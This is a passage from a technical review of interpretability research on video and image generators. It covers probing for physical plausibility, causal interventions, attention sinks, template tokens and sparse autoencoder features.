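The backward step is approximate because it should use the velocity at z, but z is still unknown, so the researchers use the velocity at z_next instead. Suppose z is a single number and the velocity always equals z. With h = 0.1, a forward step takes 2 to 2.2, and the backward step returns 2.2 − 0.22 = 1.98. With h = 0.01, the result is 1.9998. The error per step is 100 times smaller. The path needs ten times as many steps, so the total error is about ten times smaller.

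The researchers encoded each clip as a latent, ran it back to noise in 100 steps, and saved the activations of every transformer block along the way. Running the recovered noise forward restored the clip with only minor flaws. They then averaged each block's activations over all tokens, trained a linear probe on 60% of the clips to classify them as possible or impossible, and tested it on the other 40%.

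The clips came from two collections, IntPhys and InfLevel. In the impossible ones, an object might vanish behind a screen, change shape while hidden, pass through another object or float without support. The researchers tested three generators (WAN-1.3B, CogVideoX-2B and LTX-2B) and compared them with four video encoders, which turn a clip into vectors without generating video. Probes on WAN-1.3B averaged 81.27% accuracy when its input was halfway between noise and video. Probes on V-JEPA 2 ViT-L, an encoder trained to predict the representations of hidden parts of a video, averaged 71.36%. CogVideoX and LTX also scored higher than all four encoders. Probes on the input latents scored 50%, which is chance.

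Esmati and colleagues conclude that the transformer constructs the signal during denoising. The chance-level result supports this only for information that a linear probe can read. The latents must still contain the impossible event in some form, because the autoencoder can restore the clip from them. Esmati and colleagues also report no test on a generator with random weights, the control that Chen and colleagues used. Even a random transformer mixes information between frames, so part of the signal could come from the architecture rather than training.

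The lead over V-JEPA 2 also depends on the researchers' choice to average accuracy over all blocks, which penalises a network whose signal is concentrated in some of its layers. *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* (Joseph, Garrido and colleagues, 2026) found that probes of V-JEPA 2 on IntPhys were near chance in the first third of the encoder and then rose to between about 85% and 95%. The best block of WAN reached 88.90%, so the best layers of the two kinds of network may be much closer than the averages suggest.

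But on IntPhys 2, a harder benchmark with realistic scenes and moving cameras, neither the generators nor the encoders had a clear advantage. All of them scored between roughly 55% and 68%.

### Where the signal appears

At every noise level except the clean end of the path, the best block in each generator exceeded 76% accuracy. Accuracy varied more with depth than with noise level. The first two blocks were usually the worst, and the best were block 22 of 30 in WAN, 21 of 30 in CogVideoX and 17 of 28 in LTX. Esmati and colleagues consider this consistent with the encoders, where accuracy also peaks at intermediate depth. The generators peak later, though, at about 60% to 75% of the way through, compared with the middle third in V-JEPA 2.

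Probe accuracy was surprisingly sensitive to the number of backward steps. With 20 steps, WAN's recovered noise reproduced the clip with only mild loss of quality, but probe accuracy fell from 82% to 57%. Using 40 steps restored most of the lost accuracy, and calculating each step more accurately recovered part of it at 20 steps. Esmati and colleagues infer that the physical information belongs to the exact path the model would follow from noise to video. The drop could also occur because large steps produce latents unlike those the network normally processes, and the resulting errors hide a subtle difference between clips. Esmati and colleagues cite concurrent research that found similar cues in CogVideoX-2B by adding noise to clean latents, so the exact path is probably not essential.

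Esmati and colleagues also tested whether the activations contain physical quantities. They used clips of a ball in free flight, made with a two-dimensional simulator from Kang, Yue and colleagues (2025), *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*. A linear formula fitted to one block's activations recovered the ball's starting position almost perfectly in all three generators (R² of at least 0.99). For starting velocity, R² was 0.88 in WAN and about 0.99 in the other two. Both quantities are visible in the first few frames, so recovering them shows that the network represents the ball's motion, but not that it has learned the law of gravity.

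### Noise in one block at a time

To find out which blocks affect plausibility, Esmati and colleagues regenerated possible clips from their recovered noise while adding random noise to the output of one block:

new activation = activation + 0.5 · s · ε

Here s is the standard deviation of that token's activations and ε is random noise. They repeated this for every block, ran each video backwards through the intact generator, and applied the plausibility probes. The score was the change in the probe's output for "impossible" relative to "possible".

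In WAN, noise in the first nine blocks had the largest effect, peaking around blocks 3 to 5. In CogVideoX the first few blocks mattered most, and in LTX both the early and the late blocks did. The probes worked best in other blocks. Esmati and colleagues suggest that the network establishes physical structure early and that later blocks make that structure easier to read.

This experiment measures its effect with the same family of probes that found the signal, which considerably weakens the causal claim. The test is not entirely circular, because the noise doesn't target the probe. The probe also reads the finished video in a separate run without added noise, so the original noise can affect the score only by changing the video. But the probes were trained on clean clips, so they might label a video "impossible" because the noise blurred or distorted it, even if no object in it breaks a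 physical law. Noise added to an early block also passes through all the later ones, which would make early blocks seem important for almost any property.

Human ratings or a separate object-tracking network could distinguish physical errors from general damage to the videos. Without such a check, the experiment shows only that some blocks affect something the probe responds to. Esmati and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may inherit the probe's biases, and they describe their results as correlational, with only partial causal evidence.

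*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) is a much clearer case of circular scoring. A linear probe computes w · x + b from the activations x and classifies a clip as impossible if the result is positive. Alam added a multiple of w to the activations of the encoder VideoMAE and found that the same probe classified all 72 test clips as impossible. Subtracting it made the probe classify them all as possible. Both results follow from the arithmetic, because adding w always raises w · x and subtracting w always lowers it. The edit had no effect when made after layer 5, because the probe read layer 5 and a change in a later layer could not reach it. Alam instead interprets the lack of effect as evidence of where the physics is represented.

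### Motion in video encoders

Joseph and colleagues studied the encoders V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE-v2 in more detail, using simulated clips of a single rolling ball. Probes could read the ball's speed from the earliest layers, but its direction only from about a third of the way through the network. The encoders began to distinguish possible from impossible events at the same depth.

The encoders do not seem to store one velocity and reuse it for every task, as a conventional physics engine would. The directions in activation space that encode movement were almost at right angles to those that separate possible from impossible clips, so judging whether a clip is possible does not appear to reuse the representation of movement. Acceleration was readable as early as velocity, although an engine would derive one from the other. Changing the encoded direction of movement also required coordinated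 edits to dozens of dimensions.

The two tasks do share some attention heads, which process small regions of space and time. When researchers suppressed this local processing in the layers where the abilities emerge, performance fell substantially on tasks involving physics and the order of events, but changed little on classifying still pictures.

These results show that a network can distinguish physically possible clips from impossible ones without containing anything like a reusable set of physical variables. But they come from encoders, so they do not show how a generator uses its own activations.

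### Imitating the nearest training case

Tests of generated videos give a less favourable picture of what these models have learned. Kang and colleagues trained standard video generators of increasing size on simulated clips of simple shapes moving and colliding according to classical mechanics. The simulator gave the correct motion for every clip and let the researchers choose exactly which speeds, sizes and combinations to leave out of training.

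Kang and colleagues report that the models predicted motion accurately within the training range but failed outside it. The models imitated the closest training example rather than applying a general law, and making them larger did not solve the problem. The match depended most on colour, then on size, velocity and shape, in that order. For example, if every blue object in training were a square and every red one a ball, a model asked to continue the motion of a blue ball would be expected to follow the examples of blue squares.

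*ACWM-Phys* (2026) tested a model that predicts how a scene responds to actions. The model performed well within its training range and consistently worse outside it. With unfamiliar amounts of water, it generated realistic pouring, but the water ended at the wrong level. *Apple-π* (2026) found that video models have more trouble when one physical process sets the starting conditions for another, as when an object falls and then collides with something.

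In an example from *A Plausible Future Is Not a Causal Future* (2026), moving one domino should have stopped a chain before it split into two branches, but most of the dominoes beyond the gap still fell in the model's video. In another example, changing a barrel's mass should have changed where it came to rest, but the barrel rocked in nearly the same way in both videos.

### Why plausible activations don't guarantee plausible motion

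Training doesn't require a generator to act on a plausibility signal. The network learns from real videos, in which impossible events don't occur, and the objective rewards accurate denoising. Its activations may differ on an impossible clip simply because the clip is unlike anything in training. A probe can use that difference to label the clip as impossible even if no later layer uses it to correct the motion.

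Generating a plausible video also requires more precision than recognising an implausible one. If a ball moves 3 pixels per frame and disappears behind a screen for 20 frames, it should reappear 60 pixels further on. If the network overestimates the ball's speed by 10%, the generated ball will reappear 6 pixels too far along, which is visibly wrong. The same estimate is easily good enough to recognise a clip in which the ball reappears on the wrong side of the room. A generator also has to choose where the ball goes while the input is still mostly noise, whereas the probe's clip already contains the whole event.

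Researchers can get closer to what a generator would produce by measuring its denoising error, which is how inaccurately it removes noise from a clip. A higher error generally means the network assigns the clip a lower probability. *LikePhys* (2025) compares the errors on simulated clips that match except for one physical violation. In *YoCausal*, Xie, Li and colleagues (2026) played 1,232 real videos forwards and backwards, added identical noise to both versions, and counted how often the reversed one had the higher error.

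Xie and colleagues tested how well 13 video generators could detect reversed videos. Several did better than the chance level of 50%, but most were far behind people, and some fell below 50%. The researchers then compared videos that showed a clear cause and effect, such as a hammer breaking a vase, with videos that did not, such as a car cruising along a road. HunyuanVideo and two LTX models were good at detecting reversed videos in general, but did little better when the videos showed a clear cause and effect. A model can therefore be sensitive to the direction of time because it picks up on familiar patterns of motion.

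Esmati and colleagues did not compare the two abilities directly. Their evidence that generators break physical laws comes from other research, including Kang and colleagues', which used different models and different events. A direct test would have a generator continue clips of objects passing behind a screen, then check whether the probe detects the errors in those continuations.

### When a generator acts as a simulator

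A simulator has a state that users can change. If they double a ball's velocity, the next frames change accordingly. Determining whether a generator works this way requires a stricter test than probing, and the theory of causal abstraction provides one. A simple model of cause and effect is a *causal abstraction* of a more complicated one if it correctly describes how the complicated one behaves, including what happens when someone changes a variable in the middle of the computation (*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, 2021).

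Take a simple model with two variables, in which next position = position + velocity. In one clip, a ball is at 10 with velocity 2, so it will next be at 12. In another clip, a ball is at 30 with velocity 5. If we give the first ball the second one's velocity, the simple model predicts 15. We then make the corresponding change in the network by patching the activations thought to encode velocity from the second run into the first:

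- If the network now draws the ball at 15, it agrees with the simple model.
- If it still draws the ball at 12, its output does not depend on velocity at that place in the network.
- If it draws the ball at 35, the copied activations contained position as well as velocity.

A perfect match would have to hold for every input and every such change. In practice, researchers can measure how often the two agree. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses this frequency to quantify an approximate match.

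Brodjian, Hobley and Perona (2026), in *When Generative Models Act as Simulators*, adopt the idea of comparing interventions, but use it to ask whether someone can control the network through the simulator's variables. They calculate new activations from the desired state instead of copying them from another run. They don't claim that the network computes its predictions the way the simulator does.

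The experiments used small transformers, with about 25 million parameters each, trained to predict the next observation in two environments. In the board game Othello, the network receives only the list of moves. In Rayworld, two discs move at constant velocity in a plane, and the network receives each frame as a single line of pixels. The edits changed the colour of one Othello piece or moved one disc to a new position.

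The researchers tried two kinds of edit. One changes the activations until a probe gives the desired reading, much as Chen and colleagues did. The other uses an inverse map, a network trained to convert a simulator state directly into activations. They scored the next prediction only where the edit should change it:

edit score = (distance to unedited outcome − distance to edited outcome) / (sum of the two distances)

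A score of 1 means the prediction matches the edited world, and −1 means it matches the original. An edit counted as successful if it scored at least 0.4 and reduced the error over the whole output by at least a quarter. Probe accuracy in the table is relative to a guess that ignores the network, and 1 is perfect.

| Environment | Linear probe accuracy | Better of two probe-based edits | Inverse map |
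|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, normal rules | 0.975 | +0.83 | +0.81 |
| Othello, simpler placement | 0.947 | +0.35 | +0.66 |
| Othello, simpler placement, pieces never flip | 0.988 | −0.23 | −0.03 |
| Othello, normal placement, pieces never flip | 1.000 | −0.95 | −0.93 |
| Rayworld, 128 pixels | 0.872 | −0.10 | +0.59 |
| Rayworld, 8 pixels | 0.886 | +0.21 | +0.71 |

The fourth row shows that a probe can score highly on something the network hasn't learned. Under those rules, a piece's colour depends only on its square, so a probe can compute the colours from the moves. It scored 1.000 even on a network with random weights. The trained network doesn't need to represent colour separately, and every attempt to change it failed. Similarly, in most versions of Rayworld, a slightly more complex probe did almost as well on random weights as on trained ones. The study of video generators didn't include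 a comparison with random weights, so its probe scores may not reflect what the generators learned.

In Rayworld, the inverse map succeeded where probe-based edits failed. Brodjian and colleagues traced this to the way the network seems to shift recent frames and gradually refine them into the next one, without first computing where the discs are in the plane. The inverse map writes an approximation of that partly drawn frame into the network. Someone can therefore use simulator positions to control the network, even though it may not represent positions as a simulator does.

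They conclude that a generator can act as a simulator in some environments, and that probe accuracy does not predict which ones. They suggest that this depends on whether the network must store the simulator's state to predict well. If it can predict the next frame equally well by shifting earlier ones, training does not push it to store anything more.

They tested this by rendering each Rayworld frame from a different viewpoint and giving the network that viewpoint only after it had computed its internal state, so the state had to be useful for every possible view. In the 8-pixel version, one probe-based edit improved from +0.21 to +0.55 and the other from −0.07 to +0.42. The gain disappeared when the part of the network that drew the frame had access to the whole history again.

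These networks are much smaller than video generators and don't use diffusion, and the main tests cover only the next observation. But the same approach could determine what the velocity readings in WAN mean. A researcher would change the activations that encode a ball's velocity, let the generator finish the video, and check whether the ball travels at the new speed.

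## Intervention experiments on image generators

Researchers first intervened in text-to-image generators to edit pictures. They later used similar methods to find which layers and tokens supply a style, a colour or a person's face.

### Changing a word but keeping the layout

Prompt-to-Prompt, which Hertz, Mokady and colleagues introduced in 2022, edits pictures by reusing a generator's cross-attention weights. For example, the generator draws "a cat on a bicycle" and saves its cross-attention weights. It then starts again from the same noise with the prompt "a dog on a bicycle", but uses the saved weights instead of computing new ones. If a patch gave "cat" a weight of 0.8 and "bicycle" 0.2, it now receives 0.8 times the value vector of "dog" and 0.2 times that of "bicycle". The dog appears where the cat was, and the rest of the scene largely keeps its layout.

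Tang and colleagues relied on the same separation of attention weights from value vectors when they changed a rusty shovel into a wooden one. Layout also matters outside cross-attention. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) cites research on U-Nets that found structural information concentrated in self-attention, which passes information between image positions.

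In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Cross-Attention Interventions*, Maliha and Hougen (2026) remove one word from a Stable Diffusion prompt, keep the starting noise the same, and measure how much each cross-attention head's use of the words changes. This identifies heads that respond to the removal, but a head can respond strongly without having much effect on the picture.

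### Searching for a style or a character

Researchers have used causal tracing, a form of activation patching, to look for the layers that supply visual details such as a dog's appearance. Prompt-to-Prompt does not identify these layers. According to *FAIRFLOW* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), this research began with U-Nets. Researchers first looked for visual attributes across the text encoder and the U-Net. They later looked for a small share of layers with especially strong control over objects, styles or facts, so that people could edit a model by changing only those layers.

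To trace how stereotypes arise in pictures of people at work, Chen and colleagues ran FLUX.1 and Stable Diffusion 3 on pairs of prompts with the same starting noise. They copied one layer's output from the second run into the first and measured how closely the new picture resembled the second run's picture. A few layers had most of the influence. The researchers think the early ones set up the structure, the middle ones take the stereotype from the text, and the late ones spread it across the image. However, the similarity measure compares whole pictures, so a layer could score highly by changing the background as well as the person.

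Zarei and colleagues used a faster method that needs no copying to rank the layers. For each block, they calculated how much a word such as "Batman" adds to each image patch:

contribution = length of Σ (attention weight × value vector × output matrix)

The sum runs over the block's heads and includes the value vectors, which an ordinary attention map leaves out. The researchers averaged the result over patches, prompts and random seeds, then ranked the blocks.

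To test the ranking, the researchers gave the top-ranked blocks a more general prompt and the other blocks the original. For example, when the original prompt was "the Batman inside a snow globe", the top-ranked blocks received "a character inside a snow globe". If Batman disappeared but the snow globe remained, those blocks were important for drawing Batman in particular.

The study tested 1,108 artists' styles and 171 other subjects, including celebrities, landmarks and animals. The best blocks depended on the model. They were concentrated in a narrow part of SANA, a diffusion transformer with a small language model as its text encoder, and more spread out in PixArt-α. Their location also depended on the subject. In FLUX.1, the general prompt removed copyrighted characters, landmarks and celebrities more easily than animals.

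The number of blocks that had to be changed varied widely even among artists' styles. Changing the prompt in four of PixArt-α's 28 blocks was enough to remove about 80% of the styles that the researchers tested this way, but Picasso's style typically required six to eight blocks and Van Gogh's about 12.

These experiments show where in the network the prompt has to supply a name for the subject to appear, but not where the network stores what Batman looks like. A block could receive the name and pass it on to later MLPs that contain the visual details, or the text encoder could already have added some of those details to the word's vector. The small generators that Wang and colleagues trained also used different heads to place an object and to draw its shape.

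### Whether location predicts where editing works

Zarei and colleagues' ranking did not find the most effective blocks to edit in PixArt-α. They compared changing its top six blocks with changing every run of six neighbouring blocks. The best run lowered the style score from 0.848 to 0.767, while the top-ranked blocks lowered it to 0.778, a reduction about 86% as large. The ranking fell short even though it could include any six blocks and the exhaustive search covered only neighbouring ones, but it was about 28 times faster to compute.

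They also fine-tuned selected blocks to teach PixArt-α new subjects or remove artists' styles. Training nine blocks on a few photographs of a particular dog produced better results than training the whole model, and did less damage to its images of other breeds. Training five blocks removed styles about as well as full training, using about 30% less memory. But training fewer weights might protect unrelated knowledge regardless of which weights are trained. A fairer comparison would be with the same number of randomly chosen blocks, much as Kadir and Sonntag compared visual heads with random heads from the same layers.

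In a 2026 study of next-scale generators, Jiang and colleagues located the signal they targeted by layer, scale and position in the image grid. They found 94.7% of it in the first two coarse scales, before the model had drawn any fine detail. They then fine-tuned Infinity-8B to stop it generating nudity, training only the 5% of locations with the highest scores. The table shows how the choice of locations affected the results on 4,703 prompts. The last column measures how much pictures made from ordinary captions differed from real ones, so lower is better.

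| Where training changed the model | Detections of nudity | Difference from real pictures |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 211 | 29.32 |
| Whole model | 82 | 30.14 |
| Selected layers | 96 | 33.21 |
| Selected scales | 159 | 48.24 |
| Selected layers and scales | 87 | 31.87 |
| Selected layers, scales and positions | 75 | 29.90 |

Precise selection clearly worked better than selecting by layer or scale alone. Its advantage over full training was smaller and depended on how many locations were trained. Training 3% of locations resulted in 88 detections, slightly more than full training. Training 10% resulted in only 59 but made ordinary pictures worse. Training the chosen 5% also took 6 minutes instead of 35.

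Jiang and colleagues also tested an edit that required no training, in which they gave the selected locations a neutral prompt. Detections fell to 55, but the difference from real pictures rose to 52.42. Changing the input to these locations therefore had a strong effect on nudity but also damaged ordinary pictures. Locating a concept can narrow the search for a useful edit, but researchers still have to test how well each edit works and what else it changes.

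### How colour and style pass through text tokens

In their experiments on FLUX.2, Ge and colleagues tracked a property from the reference image to the new one. They used several kinds of task, including the colour test, which asked for an object "in this color". None of the instructions named the property under study.

The experiments used 2,875 editing tasks: 789 that added an object to a scene, 726 that removed one, 320 that transferred a colour, 900 that tested style, and 140 that put a particular person in a new setting. Claude Opus 4.7 judged whether each property had appeared, disappeared or moved to another picture.

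The first intervention tests what the text tokens encode by copying their activations into a run with an empty prompt and no reference image. In one example, the original instruction was to add a lamp post to an image of a church. The new run produced a lamp post in front of a church, so the text tokens had absorbed information about the scene. Some feature of the original scene appeared in 76.8% of the tasks that added an object and 69.0% of those that removed one.

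The second intervention stops either the text tokens or the new image's tokens from getting information directly from the reference. When it blocks the new image's tokens, they can still get this information through the text tokens.

In the third, the researchers ran two edits with the same instruction, different references and different starting noise. If one reference was green and the other blue, they copied text-token activations from the green run into the blue one and checked whether the new object turned green. They did this with 448 pairs for colour, 450 for style and 450 for identity. The table gives the results in per cent:

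| Intervention | What the judge looked for | Colour | Style | Person's identity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode the text tokens | Property appears | 100.0 | 91.8 | 0.0 |
| Stop text tokens reading the reference | Property is lost | 86.2 | 97.3 | 45.6 |
| Stop image tokens reading the reference | Property is lost | 13.4 | 16.4 | 76.7 |
| Copy all text tokens | Property transfers | 92.0 | 87.6 | 0.7 |
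| Copy only padding tokens | Property transfers | 85.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 |
| Copy only instruction tokens | Property transfers | 0.4 | 2.9 | 0.4 |

All three interventions support the view that colour and style pass from the reference to the text tokens and then to the new image. They are stronger evidence than the decoding rates alone. For colour, the researchers had to use a later layer and a single denoising step, because the standard version produced only a faint tint. Copying tokens between normal edits doesn't require this separate setup for colour, and it still transfers both properties in most cases.

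In another test, the researchers blocked the direct route from the reference to the new image, then removed the reference entirely after a chosen layer. Any colour or style that still appeared in the new image must have entered the text tokens by that layer. In the examples they showed, style still appeared when they removed the reference after the eighth double-stream block, and colour when they removed it after the tenth single-stream block. When they removed it much earlier, the new image had neither.

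The direct route matters most for identity, but the evidence that identity bypasses the text is weaker. Ge and colleagues say that cutting the text route barely affects identity, yet the judge no longer recognised the person in 45.6% of cases. Copying the text tokens almost never transferred a face, so these tokens probably do not contain its exact appearance. They could still contain information about a person's age or build, or the cut could disrupt the picture more generally. In one example, the cut made a girl look younger and changed the colour of her shirt.

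The padding result is surprising because padding tokens contain none of the user's instruction. They fill the unused places when an instruction is shorter than the fixed-length text sequence. Copying them alone transferred colour and style almost as often as copying all the text tokens, so the padding tokens must contain most of the useful information about the reference, and the instruction tokens very little.

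Stopping only the padding from reading the reference removed colour in 70.0% of cases and style in 62.9%, less often than blocking all the text tokens did. Ge and colleagues suggest that when the padding is blocked, some information moves to the instruction tokens or takes a backup route. They also suggest that the amount of padding limits how much information about a reference the text can carry. Researchers could test this by varying the amount of padding.

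The two routes may exist because words can describe a colour, a drawing style or a type of scene, but not every detail of a face. Qwen-Image-Edit has a similar division built into its design. A vision-language model processes the reference's content, while a separate encoder preserves its exact appearance. FLUX.2 seems to have developed its division during training.

### Template tokens and the identity of an object

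Some other text tokens do not describe the picture. Qwen-Image uses a vision-language model as its text encoder and places each prompt in a chat template. The generator receives the prompt followed by five template tokens, which mark the end of the user's turn and the start of the assistant's.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Text Template Tokens Are Implicit Semantic Registers in Diffusion Transformers*, found that template tokens receive far more attention than their content would suggest. On 553 short prompts, they received 76% of the attention from image tokens to text. With much longer prompts, the prompt tokens together received more attention than the template tokens, but each template token still received about seven times as much as the average prompt token.

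The encoder could have copied the prompt's meaning into the template tokens, since they come after the prompt. To test this, the researchers combined the words of one prompt with the template tokens of another, and the picture still matched the first prompt. They also averaged the template tokens over 100 prompts and used the average with 40 new prompts. The median similarity to the original picture was 0.99 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. A few pictures changed, sometimes to a different object, but standard guidance, which strengthens the prompt's effect, largely corrected these changes. The template tokens therefore start with little or no information about the prompt.

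Inside the generator, the template tokens' access to the image seems to matter more than their access to the prompt. Li and colleagues ran a distilled version of the generator for one denoising step and stopped the template tokens from attending to either the prompt or the image, starting with the first block and then including more. A generated apple stayed largely intact when the tokens couldn't attend to the prompt. Cutting off their access to the image had little effect in the first block alone, but destroyed the apple once the first two blocks were included.

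They infer that information follows this route:

1. In the first block, image tokens read the object's identity from the prompt.
2. In the second, template tokens read that identity from the image tokens.
3. In later blocks, image tokens can read it back from the template tokens, which helps preserve the object.

A second experiment tested which heads determine the object in the picture. The researchers ran the model on "An apple" and "A banana", then copied queries, keys and values from the banana run into the apple run, one head after another. When they started with the heads that read the prompt most, the picture moved towards a portrait of a person, which is what the model draws with an empty prompt, and did not become a banana. When they started with the heads that read the prompt least, a banana appeared after they had copied about 18% of the 1,440 heads.

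The heads that attended most strongly to the prompt were poor places to change the object, so methods that locate knowledge by measuring attention to a word may pick the wrong parts of the network. Zarei and colleagues' ranking could still be useful, because they scored whole blocks rather than individual heads and included the value vectors as well as attention.

The head experiment also copied information from the image tokens, so the banana may not have come from the template tokens. When Li and colleagues copied only the template tokens' queries, keys and values, the apple soon broke down but no banana appeared. Copying only those of the prompt tokens had little effect until nearly all the blocks were included, and again produced no banana. They conclude that the prompt tokens and especially the image tokens also carry part of the object's identity.

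The evidence for template tokens is therefore weaker than that for padding in FLUX.2. Copying padding from one edit to another usually transferred the intended colour or style. Disturbing template tokens can destroy an object, but copying them did not specify a new one. Template tokens seem to help maintain an object's identity, which other tokens also contain. The main tests used one denoising step, so they do not show that template tokens preserve an object from step to step.

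### Removing the heads that read the prompt

Li and colleagues used their ranking to reduce computation in the full model. They removed the heads that read the prompt most, but only during the last 80% of denoising steps, because the model establishes the object's identity early. Removing 360 of the 1,440 heads (25%) for 80% of the steps saves 20% of the computation in joint attention.

Accuracy on GenEval, which tests whether pictures contain the requested objects, numbers, colours and positions, fell slightly, from 76.1 to 74.7, but a score that predicts how much people will like the pictures fell from 9.56 to 8.76. Removing 216 heads saved only 12% of the computation, but the two scores fell only to 75.8 and 9.47.

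The GenEval score depended heavily on which heads were removed. With 288 heads removed, it was 75.5 for the heads that attended most to the prompt, 69.6 for those that attended most to the template, and 51.3 for random heads. Removing the prompt-attending heads late in generation therefore lowers the score less than removing the same number of other heads. These heads may still matter earlier, when the image's content is still being determined.

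The same figures make it less clear that template tokens are especially important. Removing the heads that attend to template tokens did more damage than removing the prompt-reading heads, but much less than removing heads chosen at random. A random selection can include heads that connect image patches to each other, and removing even a few of those can break a picture into incoherent pieces.

### Which attention sinks a generator needs

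Template tokens behave like attention sinks, because they receive a large share of attention though they start with little content of their own. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* compares sinks in two diffusion models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with those in the next-scale generator Infinity-2B. In the diffusion models, sinks tend to occur within the text, at the boundary between text and image tokens, and in the corners of the picture. In Infinity, the strongest sink is the first token, which represents the whole picture at the coarsest scale.

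The study used three interventions on the 50 heads with the strongest sinks in each model. The mildest subtracts 10 from a sink's matching scores before softmax. If a sink had 90% of a head's attention, this would reduce its share to about 0.04%. The second sets the sink's value vector to zero, so it still receives attention but contributes nothing. The third removes the whole head.

In the diffusion models, the first two interventions changed four measures of quality by less than 1% on average. Removing the heads lowered the average by 4.19% in FLUX.1 and 2.36% in Z-Image. In Infinity, the three interventions lowered it by 2.79%, 5.45% and 6.56%, respectively. Removing a head also removes its attention to every other token, so the larger effect does not show that the sink itself was important.

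The study also removed the sink tokens themselves. The table gives GenEval scores:

| Model | Tokens removed | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1 | Three sinks, at every denoising step | 67.14 | 64.81 |
| Infinity-2B | First token, from the first scale onwards | 64.56 | 11.37 |
| Infinity-2B | First token, from the second scale onwards | 64.56 | 22.78 |
| Infinity-2B | First token, from the third scale onwards | 64.56 | 53.82 |
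| Infinity-2B | First token, from the fourth scale onwards | 64.56 | 62.90 |

Removing these three sinks from FLUX.1 does little harm, and two other quality scores rose slightly. Infinity needs its first token early in generation but mostly works without it after producing several scales. Even then, removing the token from the fourth scale lowered a score on longer, more detailed prompts from 81.84 to 73.87.

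The damage to Infinity does not prove that the model needs an attention sink, since its first token is also the first version of the picture, and every later scale builds on it. By the fourth scale, the other tokens contain much of the same information. This fits Jiang and colleagues' finding that most of the concept signals they targeted were in the first two scales.

The study removed different kinds of tokens from FLUX.1 and Qwen-Image because FLUX.1's text encoders have no chat template. The FLUX.1 result therefore may not conflict with the claim that Qwen-Image uses sinks to preserve objects. Qwen-Image might store information in its template tokens, while FLUX.1 might use its sinks mainly to receive attention that has no better target. *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models* also cites a causal analysis by Wu and Summa, who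 argue that sinks in diffusion transformers are not essential for matching pictures to prompts.

The experiments on heads also leave the question open. In Z-Image, removing the 50 heads with the strongest sinks lowered the GenEval score from 76.18 to 72.94, while removing 50 random heads lowered it to 74.02. In Qwen-Image, removing random heads did far more damage than removing the heads that attended most to the template. The two studies removed different numbers of heads at different stages of generation, so the scores alone do not show whether sinks have different roles in the two models.

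Researchers could test whether the template tokens in Qwen-Image act mainly as attention sinks or store an object's identity by replacing their activations midway through the network with an average over many prompts. The tokens could still receive attention, but they would no longer contain information about a particular object. If the model still generated the apple, it would need the tokens mainly as sinks. If the apple disappeared, and restoring the tokens' original activations brought it back, that would be much stronger evidence that they store its identity.

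## Sparse features and traced circuits in multimodal models

Copying a token or removing an attention head affects all the information that token or head carries. When Ge and colleagues copied text tokens from one edit to another, the colour moved, but anything else in those tokens could have moved too. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders split activations into smaller parts, so a researcher can try to change the part for "red" without changing the rest.

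### Why one neuron has several meanings

Neurons often respond to several different concepts, like the CLIP neuron that responds to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. *TIDE* (Huang, Zhuo and colleagues, 2026) attributes this problem to superposition, in which a network represents more features than its activations have dimensions.

Suppose an activation has only two numbers but must represent three properties. The network could give them directions at equal angles: "cat" = (1, 0), "dog" = (−0.5, 0.87) and "boat" = (−0.5, −0.87). Each property changes the first number, so that number has no single meaning. But if only a dog is present, the activation's dot products with the three directions are −0.5, 1 and −0.5, and setting the negative values to zero leaves only "dog". If all three properties are present at equal strength, they add up to (0, 0), which is the same activation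 as when none is present. Superposition therefore works only when few properties occur together.

A sparse autoencoder relies on the same condition. It takes an activation x, computes a list of feature strengths z, and uses them to rebuild the activation as x̂. Olson, Hinck and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models*, give the basic version:

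z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and W_dec usually has many more columns than x has numbers. The first part of the loss penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises the total strength of the active features. Suppose one feature of strength 2 reconstructs an activation with an error of 0.05, while four features of strength 1 reconstruct it perfectly. At λ = 0.1, the losses are 0.25 and 0.4, so training favours the single feature. At λ = 0.01, they are 0.07 and 0.04, so training favours the four. A common alternative, called TopK, drops the second part of the loss and keeps only the k strongest features.

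Olson and colleagues checked whether the resulting features have more structure than arbitrary directions. In the image encoder DINOv2, they looked for features that respond to more than 99% of the classes in a broader category, such as whales or woodwind instruments. Of 491,520 dictionary features, 479 (about one in a thousand) passed this strict test, compared with 6 of 491,520 random directions and none of the encoder's own 61,440 dimensions.

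Researchers edited pictures using directions in a model's activations before they trained sparse autoencoders on image generators. Mazur and colleagues recount that Kwon, Jeong and Uh, among others, found directions at the bottleneck of a U-Net, where the image grid is smallest, that change an attribute of the picture. Such a direction can be used to edit one property, but finding it doesn't reveal what else an activation contains. Researchers use sparse autoencoders to try to identify all the features in an activation.

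### Composition, detail and colour in SDXL Turbo

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled U-Net that can generate an image in one step. They chose the four blocks with the largest effect on the image, out of 11 with cross-attention, and trained a dictionary of 5,120 features for each on what the block adds to the residual stream.

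The researchers then added or subtracted individual features in chosen areas of the image while the model generated it. Of the four blocks, an early one seemed to set the composition, a later one to add details, and the last to fill in colour, texture and style. The block in the middle of the network had no clear role.

For a larger test, the researchers used pairs of prompts that differed in one respect, such as a pig with big eyes and a bunny with big eyes, and started both runs from the same noise. A segmentation network marked the animal in each picture. The researchers then subtracted features of one animal and added features of the other, choosing those whose activation differed most between the runs. They tested nine kinds of edit, with 20 to 47 pairs each. In eight of them, editing dictionary features brought the picture closer to the new prompt than editing neurons did, for the same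 amount of visual change. The exception was deleting objects, where in one example the object moved elsewhere.

Copying the block's entire output in the marked area, without a dictionary, was also highly effective. The dictionary's main benefit is finer control, because it lets researchers transfer a few features instead of the whole output.

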